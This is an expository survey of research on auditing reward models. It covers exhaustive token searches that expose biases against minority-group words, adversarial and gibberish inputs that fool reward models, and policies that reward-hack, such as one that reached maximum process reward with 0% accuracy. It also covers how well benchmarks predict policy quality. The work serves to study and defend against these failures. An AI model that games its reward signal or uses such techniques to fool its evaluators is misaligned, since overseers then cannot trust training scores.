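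Testing every input can find errors that a random sample would probably miss. According to *RLIBM-32* (2021), the 32-bit functions in Intel's library and in glibc, a standard library on Linux, don't give the correctly rounded result for every input. Some errors occur only when the exact answer lies extremely close to the boundary between two roundings.

At 64 bits, the same test would take about 98,000 years. *Ziv* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) instead tested three new 64-bit functions on a billion random inputs and found no errors. If the inputs were drawn uniformly, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper bound of about 55 billion wrong results among the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs.

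### Ten reward models and one question

Christian and colleagues chose ten open reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models rank pairs of responses correctly. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining a language model, called the base model. Four of the ten used Google's Gemma 2 as the base, and six used versions of Meta's Llama 3.

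The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a complete answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. These include words, parts of words, emoji, blank spaces and fragments of computer code. The audit therefore covers every possible one-token answer to this question.

An auditor still has to recognize which scores are wrong. Nobody can judge 256,000 scores individually, so the researchers read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and used word lists compiled by experts to look for patterns in the rest.

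Two reward models from the same developer scored the answers very differently. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "love" highest, along with "felicity" and "sonder" (the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs, profanity and words for violence, but also to "pathologist". The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to code fragments.

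The rankings were positively correlated across all ten models, but some pairs agreed much more closely than others. Models close together on the leaderboard tended to rank tokens similarly. Leaderboard position and base model together explained 80% of the variation in similarity, though this figure is based on only 45 pairs.

Both models also gave very low scores to words that name minority groups. In the Llama-based model, a word for gay people had the second-lowest score of all 128,000 tokens. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear often in the unsafe responses that annotators reject, so the reward model learns to penalize the words themselves, which would make them spurious features. This explanation is plausible but untested, and they note that poor documentation of training data makes it hard to trace a behaviour to its cause.

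The complete search was useful because a random sample of 1,000 tokens would have had less than a 1% chance of including that word. Sampling would have been enough for the broader findings, since a random sample of 2,000 tokens can estimate the rank correlation between two models to within about 0.05.

### Wording and word frequency

The researchers repeated the search with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and compared the scores with lists that rate words from negative to positive. For "greatest", more positive words scored higher, and in eight of the ten models scores rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. For "worst", more negative words scored higher. On average the slope was steeper among negative words, but only five models showed this.

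Christian and colleagues compare this to how people pay more attention to merits when choosing an option and to drawbacks when rejecting one. They suggest that asking annotators only which response is better may leave reward models less able to tell bad responses apart. The pattern appeared in half the models, so it only weakly supports this suggestion.

A firmer result is that the scores for the "worst" question were not simply the reverse of those for the "best" question. Many tokens scored badly on both, while "sonder", "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both. So an auditor can't work out the scores for one question from the full set of scores for its opposite.

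Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. Part of the reason could be that positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis after adjusting for sentiment:

| Question | Models favouring common words | After adjusting for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

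They compare this to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often, and suspect that the word frequencies the base model learned affect the reward. The adjustment removes most of the effect for "best", so the evidence for a general bias is mixed. Common words may also score higher because they are better answers than obscure ones.

### A comparison with human rankings

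To check whether the scores were right, the researchers compared them with human judgements that had played no part in training the models. These came from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two Wikipedia items with pictures, asks which they rank higher, and turns the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The data covered 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users among more than 7,000 items. The researchers then gave the reward models a prompt asking for the greatest "thing, person, or concept" and had them score every item as an answer.

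On average, a model and the human ranking put about 65% of pairs in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.29), while two models agreed on about 78%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320th.

People ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The website's users are unrepresentative volunteers, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. The difference between the two tasks might explain it. Annotators could reasonably reject any answer that names an ethnic group as the greatest thing ever, and a reward model that learned this would score all such answers low. Comparing the scores of different ethnic groups would help distinguish this explanation from a bias against one group.

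### Where completeness ends

The number of possible answers grows by a factor of 128,000 with each added token. If searching all one-token answers took one minute, longer searches would take:

| Tokens in the answer | Possible answers | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 | 1 minute |
| 2 | 16 billion | 89 days |
| 3 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 31,000 years |
| 10 | 10⁵¹ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ years |

The prompt can vary in just as many ways, and each new prompt requires another complete search.

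For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method developed to find jailbreaks. It starts from a string with a fixed number of tokens, such as a row of x's, uses gradients to guess which token swaps would change the score most, tries them and repeats. The search covers only a tiny part of the space and may miss the highest or lowest score.

They ran it on the smallest Gemma-based model. For the original question, the word "LOVE" scored 4.56 alone and 9.05 between two pairs of asterisks, which mark bold text. Bold formatting added about 4.5 points, nearly a third of the range of one-token scores. The complete search could not have revealed this, because the effect depends on a combination of tokens.

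Other results matched the one-token search. Code fragments scored low for both "best" and "worst", and answers that called the question subjective scored high for both. A word for Jewish people appeared in low-scoring strings for both "greatest" and "worst", which suggests that the model penalized the word regardless of the question. Many high-scoring strings were ungrammatical, such as one that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

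### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could have been specific to one prompt. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad. They used a list of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "ability", or with communion, such as "family" and "friends". For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. These differences were medium-sized, and they reversed for the negative questions.

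The base models already differed in the same way. To show this, the researchers used the formula for optimization with a KL penalty in reverse, treating the difference between two language models' log probabilities as the reward that would turn the first into the second. Used directly, this reward takes extreme values for tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it:

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

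where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give to a token. If p is 10⁻¹² and q is 10⁻⁹, the difference in logarithms is 6.9, but the weighted value is only about 3 in a billion.

"Freedom" had the highest weighted value for the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, and "Love" had the second-lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Since the weighting ignores tokens that neither model is likely to produce, these differences concern answers the models might give.

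Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family of language models, still differed from the other two after 100,000. They also found a large gap between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The developers of those two models had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its biases too. The original contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from models of this type, so it may be larger than usual.

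A developer could inspect every comparison in the training data and still miss this kind of bias, because it comes from the base model and training on the comparisons doesn't remove it.

### Whether one-token scores affect a policy

Policies rarely answer an open question with a single token, so a strange score for such an answer may never influence training. The bold "LOVE" example also shows that a token's score on its own poorly predicts its score in a longer answer. The 2025 paper says it is unclear how the biases interact with the base model and the KL penalty during training. In their later paper, Christian and colleagues say the differences matter for how trained language models behave, but they infer this from the reward models' top ten tokens and did not train a policy to check.

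Very short answers can come to dominate a model's output during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed into empty openings such as "Solution", which a language model acting as judge accepted as correct.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models on full sentences, including two of the original ten, by scoring stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of short texts. One of those two, from the developer Skywork, favoured the anti-stereotypical continuation in 57% of pairs about race but only 36% of pairs about gender. A low score for a racial group's name as a one-word answer therefore does not necessarily mean that a model prefers racist sentences. A model's base family was also a better predictor than its benchmark rank of how well it avoided racial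 and religious stereotypes, which supports the idea that reward models inherit biases from their base models.

Other biases depend on the prompt, so a search over answers to a fixed prompt cannot find them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a newer Skywork model gave identical responses higher rewards when the prompt described a white or male person. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with people's opinions on controversial topics and found that the models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly.

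The most direct evidence that such biases reach a system's output comes from image generation. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender predicted the scores of reward models meant to judge image quality, and that optimizing images against these models measurably changed what the images showed. This shows that optimization can spread a demographic bias, but because the models scored whole images, it doesn't show that one-token scores would have predicted that bias.

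## Random inputs against optimized inputs

Auditors can score every possible answer only when the answers are very short, so they have to choose which longer ones to score. They can draw unusual inputs at random to check whether the reward model behaves badly outside its training data, or they can use its scores to search for inputs that it overrates. Zhang, Huo and colleagues did both with the same reward model in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) and got opposite results.

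### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

The reward model, built by Skywork, ranked first on RewardBench 2. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts covering facts, creative writing and opinions, and had it score a GPT-5 answer to each. For the random test, they gave it eight responses per prompt, each made of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

For the search, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn high scores from the reward model. A fixed substitution replaced the language model's tokens with others before scoring, so the reward model received gibberish whatever the language model wrote. The search used only the scores and needed no access to the reward model's weights. The researchers tried two substitutions:

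| Responses | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Optimized, first substitution | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Optimized, second substitution | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The search produced repeated programming terms mixed with punctuation and fragments of several languages. This text scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

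The substitution alone did not cause the high scores. Before any training, text from the second version scored −18.15 on average and beat GPT-5's answer about 1% of the time.

A second Skywork reward model, built on Qwen, gave similar results. Optimized gibberish averaged 16.86 with one kind of substitution and 14.81 with the other, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers and −7.94 for random tokens. But 1% of the random texts scored higher than GPT-5's answer, so a random sample would have given an auditor of this model some warning.

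### Why the random sample missed it

There are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 2,048 tokens, and nearly all of them resemble the random ones, so random sampling tests only typical gibberish. None of the 800 random texts beat GPT-5's answers, which by the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 0.4% of such texts would. This is almost certainly true, but it doesn't limit how high gibberish can score.

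The spread of the random scores does not indicate that limit either. On average, the eight scores for a prompt ranged from −4.16 to −2.33. If they followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.64, and the best optimized average would lie more than 70 standard deviations above the random average. An auditor extrapolating from the random scores would have judged such a result impossible.

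The search succeeded because each score influenced what the language model produced next. As in greybox fuzzing, gibberish that scores slightly better than the rest can lead to gibberish that scores better still. The results also fit Jenner's argument about unfamiliar inputs, which holds even if almost all such inputs score badly.

Even part of a successful text could look harmless. When Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the first version short, the average score stayed below GPT-5's at every length they tested up to 1,792 tokens, then rose from about 7 to more than 30 over the last 256 tokens.

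The search had much more freedom than ordinary training allows, since it used no KL penalty and the substitution took the text out of natural language. As a rough illustration, if an ordinary language model gave each token of the gibberish a probability of one in 10,000, a policy that always produced this text would incur a penalty of about 19,000β. The best gibberish scored 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, so the penalty would outweigh the gain for any β above about 0.0014. Repetition makes later tokens easier to predict, which would reduce the penalty somewhat. The experiment shows how far a weakly restrained optimizer can raise the score, but does not show what a policy would learn in ordinary training.

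### Searching for readable errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a search closer to ordinary training. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write overrated responses directly, without scrambling them. A readable response with a high score may simply be good, however, so the search needs some sign that the score is wrong. Adv-RM gets one from a second reward model. It looks for responses with a high value of

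R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under test, R₂ is the score from the second model, and λ is a weight between 8 and 12. Both scores are in standard deviations from the average. The search also requires R₁ to be higher than the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt.

The large weight matters because reward models can differ on how good a good response is. With λ = 10, a response that scores 3 on the first model and 1 on the second gets 3 − 10 = −7, while a response that scores 1 and −1 gets 1 + 10 = 11. The scores differ by 2 in both cases, but only the second response scores below average on one of the models. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the success rate in a simulated test fell from 93% to 16%.

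Disagreement is a useful signal only when it is large. In the simulation, a third reward model supplied the true reward. Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with true reward for ordinary responses (−0.05), but strongly negatively correlated with it for responses that the search had found (−0.70). Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is good for finding errors, but that penalizing it throughout policy training may mostly add noise.

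They then attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the response above another response that a judge preferred. As a comparison, they trained policies in the ordinary way for three times as many steps as gave the best results:

| Reward model | Prolonged ordinary training, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge |
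|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 overrated text without punctuation. The human figures come from only 50 examples per method. The AI judges disagreed widely about Llama-Nemotron, perhaps because judges can also overrate the same responses.

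In the simulation, Bukharin and colleagues also tested random readable text by taking responses written for other prompts and checking whether the reward model overrated them. None of these attacks succeeded on the 128 test prompts, while Adv-RM succeeded on all of them. The contrast between random and optimized inputs therefore also holds when the random inputs are readable.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues took about 1,000 of the responses they had found, paired each with a better one, added the pairs to the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. They then repeated the search and retraining. Policies trained on the resulting reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In the simulation, the best true reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was less over-optimization.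 Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the policy worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. Training on random responses from other prompts also worked fairly well, although the reward model had never overrated such responses.

### Using the reward model to find its own errors

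*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that finds a reward model's errors without using a second reward model. It starts with language models whose responses are mostly of a known kind. One is trained to give the kind of response that people preferred, and another is trained on the same data with the labels reversed.

At each step, REFORM chooses among the first language model's most probable next tokens, favouring the one that lowers the reward most, with some weight given to fluency. This should produce a good response that the reward model underrates. With the second language model, it favours tokens that raise the reward, which should produce a bad response that the reward model overrates.

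Pathmanathan and Huang generated new responses for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They added the responses that reversed a ranking to the training set, making it about 10% larger, and retrained the model. They then altered the test responses by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, and misspelling or capitalizing harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the retrained model's accuracy by less than the original's, although it did slightly worse on capitalization.

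On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops were three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. An AI judge rated responses from best-of-16 and two kinds of policy training about as harmful as before, or slightly less so.

REFORM's search had a clear advantage only in finding good responses that the reward model underrated. Random edits, and an attribute-based method like that of Jiang and colleagues, found overrated bad responses about as well as REFORM did. Overrated responses are the more dangerous error because a policy in training would exploit them, and in this case simpler tests could find them.

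### What a failed search proves

If a search finds gibberish that outscores a good answer, the reward model has a flaw. Readable outputs that a search flags need a human check, because annotators did not confirm about a fifth of those Adv-RM found for two of the three reward models. A search that finds nothing may have missed flaws that the reward model does have.

In *Reward Under Attack*, for example, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. They searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, gave to flawed solutions. The search failed. With the longest string added, the average score of eight new solutions fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

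They then trained a small language model with the same reward model as its only source of reward. Within 100 training steps, the score reached 1.0, the maximum, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

A solution's score was that of its lowest-scoring step. The search could only add text to flawed solutions, so the wrong step always remained, but the policy could avoid wrong steps by leaving out the mathematics altogether. An auditor who relied on the failed search would have approved a reward model that the policy exploited almost immediately in ordinary training.

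Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, attacked the same model from another starting point. They edited correct solutions so that the final answer became wrong, and counted a success whenever the score rose. When they used the average of the step scores, they found 44 successes, with gains of up to 0.294. Most of the strongest attacks padded the solution with confident-sounding checks. For example, adding four padding steps that average 0.95 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the overall average to 0.775. When they used the lowest step score instead, which padding cannot raise, they found only one success.

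They excluded their test of another reward model. It recorded no successes only because their program could not read the model's scores and returned zero every time.

A small search can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested reward models alongside models that rank passages for search engines. They trained one ranking model to resist misspellings and similar edits. A search limited to about 8,000 altered texts fooled it in 9% of cases, while a search 16 times larger fooled it in 78%.

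Recording how much of the space a search has covered does not remove the uncertainty. Shihab and Afrin simulated a grid of 576 kinds of attack whose severity they knew. After they had repaired 96% of the kinds, the worst remaining one was still 62% as severe as the worst at the start. They also proved that no share below 100% can, by itself, guarantee a lower maximum. A guarantee needs a limit on how much the score gain can differ between similar attacks:

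worst remaining gain ≤ ε + L × r

Here ε is the largest gain among the tested attacks, r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and L is the most that the gain can change per unit of distance. Shihab and Afrin illustrated the formula with 25 kinds of edit, using ε = 0.02, L = 0.46 and r = 1. The resulting bound of 0.48 is higher than the worst gain they had found before any repair, and it is not guaranteed to hold because they estimated L from their data.

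With only 25 kinds of edit, a sophisticated search was unnecessary. Random edits found successes in 48% of the kinds, compared with 40% for a search that built on its earlier finds. Searching helps more when good attacks are too rare to find by chance, as in the gibberish experiment.

### Flaws that reward models share

Like DeepXplore's search for disagreements, Adv-RM can miss errors that its models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that every reward model overrates. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits each model's error into a part common to all the models and a part specific to that model. Only the specific parts contribute to disagreement, so detecting the common part requires evidence beyond the scores, such as human judgements, or further assumptions.

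Process reward models can share such flaws. Shihab and Afrin took the edited solutions that the Qwen model had scored above the correct originals and gave them to a second process reward model, with a different base model. It also scored every one of them above the original. Of the attacks that succeeded against the second model, 93% also succeeded against the Qwen model. The second model's scores rose by at most 0.005 on the first set, so measuring how much the two models disagreed might still have flagged the worst cases. Checking only whether they ranked the solutions differently would have missed every case in that set.

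Using models from different developers does not fully solve the problem. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four language models from different families were all wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions, usually because they made the same assumption. On one question, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. At least one model was right on each of 530 mathematics problems, so the overlap in errors depends on the subject. These models were answering questions rather than scoring responses, but reward models built from them could inherit the same assumptions.

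### Attacking repaired models again

After two rounds of retraining, Adv-RM's search no longer succeeded against the reward models. Retraining can therefore remove the flaws that this search finds, but a different or larger search might find others. Experiments from 2026 suggest that repaired models become harder to attack but still have serious flaws.

Shihab and Afrin retrained the Qwen model on successful attacks and then ran a new search on problems they had not used for the repair. The search succeeded on 8 of 54 problems before the repair and on 2 to 4 afterwards. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2, so the worst remaining attack was still more than half as strong as the worst one before the repair. Retraining on random attacks worked at least as well as retraining on attacks from the more sophisticated search. The new search used the same kinds of edit as the old one, so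 it does not show whether the repair protects against other kinds.

Tamber and colleagues tested several kinds of attack. They trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters to resist a mixture of them, then used their larger search to edit rejected responses until these outscored the preferred ones:

| Attack | Success before retraining | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
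|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and changes to word order | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps chosen with gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Word swaps that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

In the averages, a failed attack counts as 512 steps, the search limit. Retraining made every attack slower, but the word swaps still nearly always succeeded. Protection against one kind of attack did not reliably extend to others, particularly from edits of existing words to insertions of unrelated sentences, or the reverse.

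In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) repaired rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge applies in place of a learned reward model. They tested each rubric with an answer designed to satisfy the criteria while being as useless as possible. The rubric passed only if an honest answer outscored the useless one by a clear margin, and nearly 99% of AI-written rubrics failed. They revised each failed rubric up to twice, then used it for training even if it could still fail against a new useless answer. Adding this step to a system that already improved its own tasks and rubrics raised a policy's score on a medical benchmark by 2.7 points.

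Partial protection also helped in ordinary policy training. Tamber and colleagues trained policies against two reward models with 8 billion parameters, one of which had been strongly trained to resist attacks. With the larger of two KL penalties, an AI judge preferred the response from the policy trained on the more resistant model in 45.8% of comparisons, preferred the other policy's response in 38.9%, and called the rest ties. The first policy also stayed closer to the reference policy. The two reward models' average benchmark accuracies were 67.1% and 66.9%, which gave almost no indication of this difference.

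## Benchmark accuracy and the policies that reward models produce

Tamber and colleagues compared two reward models with almost the same benchmark accuracy, but the resulting policies differed noticeably. Many developers choose reward models by benchmark scores because a benchmark takes minutes to run, while training and testing a policy takes far longer. In principle, a reward model can pass any fixed test and still produce a bad policy, so only experiments can show how well the scores predict policy quality.

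### How the benchmarks work

*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gives 50%. Every reward model scores the same responses, and none of those responses come from a policy optimized against the model under test.

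*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from people's real conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. A wrong answer may contain a subtle factual error or break an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Some prompts, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. A reward model loses marks on these if it scores "red" above "green" by more than it scores right answers above wrong ones.

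Apart from that last group, the benchmarks don't measure the size of an error. Ranking a pair wrongly by 0.1 lowers the score as much as ranking it wrongly by 20, although the larger error is far more likely to dominate a policy's output after optimization.

### A large reward model in place of people

Studying how optimization affects the true reward requires measuring it repeatedly during training, which is too expensive to do with human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which typically rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

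Two simple curves fitted the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and let R be the gain in gold score:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The slope of the best-of-N curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

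| Responses drawn (N) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Halving β would move the peak from 148 draws to 24 million. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore make best-of-N over-optimization almost irrelevant in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because its KL divergence keeps growing as training continues.

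Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and that curve then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence.

Gao and colleagues also found what they call weak evidence that held-out loss predicts the outcome. Proxies with similar loss reached similar gold scores at N = 1,000, whether the loss came from a larger network or more data. The setup made this result more likely, because all the proxies shared an architecture and learned from the same gold model. The gold model had that architecture too, so it and the proxies may have shared errors that people would have noticed.

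Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the over-optimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link between accuracy and policies directly. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured how accurately the proxy ranked RewardBench responses by the gold model's standard, and how much of the possible improvement its policy achieved:

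(gain in gold score from optimizing the proxy) / (gain in gold score from optimizing the gold model itself)

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. A correlation of 0.75 is respectable, but proxies with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. When they picked the most accurate proxy for PPO, its policy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52. The score would be 1 if the pick were always the best of the nine and 0.5 if it were always second.

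Under ideal conditions, accuracy would determine the outcome. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Wen and colleagues calculated the resulting relationship numerically, and it simplifies to

share of the proxy's gain that is real = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the gain would be real; at 75%, half; and at 90%, about 90%. Gao and colleagues proved that the gold score would also never fall, however long the optimization continued, so they concluded that the falls in their experiments must have another cause. They attribute the falls mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, where its errors no longer behave like random noise. Wen and colleagues found that the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another, even among proxy-gold pairs with similar accuracy.

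They then varied the test responses to see which predicted the policies best:

- Taking all the responses from the model that they would later optimize gave no consistent benefit. The correlation was 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for the original mixture.
- For best-of-N, the most informative pairs set a middling response against a poor one. For PPO, they set a very good response against a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further toward high-scoring responses.
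- Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by only two or three hundredths. With a fixed budget for human comparisons, the extra responses gave PPO no significant advantage.

### Tests that predict over-optimization

Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in their training labels. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 14 reward models from various developers on mathematics problems, where a correct final answer can stand in for the true reward. They defined the degree of over-optimization as

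γ = (area between the true and proxy curves) / (area under the true curve)

with both curves drawn against the amount of best-of-N optimization. A γ of 0 means that the two curves coincide. Reward models with a low γ tended to produce better policies, and γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But measuring it took more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would predict it.

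They tried 16 designs. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the test results explain, for six of them and for two different policies:

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r², mathematics model | r², general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 written by a person | 1 from GPT-4 before alignment training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
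| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 from randomly chosen models | 3 from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, where accuracy predicted almost nothing about the resulting policies. The correct solutions were written by humans and averaged 219 tokens, while the wrong ones were machine-written and averaged 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length or style without checking the mathematics. The variety of mistakes also mattered more than their number, as three wrong solutions from different models were far more useful than three versions of the same one.

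Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark purely to predict γ. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ explained only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83%. With 16 designs and only 14 reward models, chance could account for some of the differences among the best designs.

Results from human voters are less favourable to the original benchmark. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained copies of a language model against different reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous responses. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results in these votes. This may be because developers had tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect such tuning because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed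 less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own.

### Best-of-N follows the benchmark, PPO does not

RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They used a fairly weak version of Tulu because stronger models answered so many of the questions correctly that the choice of reward model mattered less.

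They then trained the same version of Tulu with PPO against 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Five of the 17 show the pattern:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, highest score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built from Tulu, moderate score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built from Tulu, very low score | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built from Tulu, trained on other prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
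| Built from Llama Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Very bad reward models damaged the policies trained with them, and these models scored low on the benchmark. But nine Tulu-based reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of these policies came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score.

The Llama-based model had the highest benchmark score and the best picks in best-of-16, yet PPO against it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so even a small mismatch between policy and reward model can matter. Lowering the KL penalty didn't solve the problem. The other benchmarks that Malik and colleagues checked didn't predict the small improvement either. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's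 training recipe to one's own model instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

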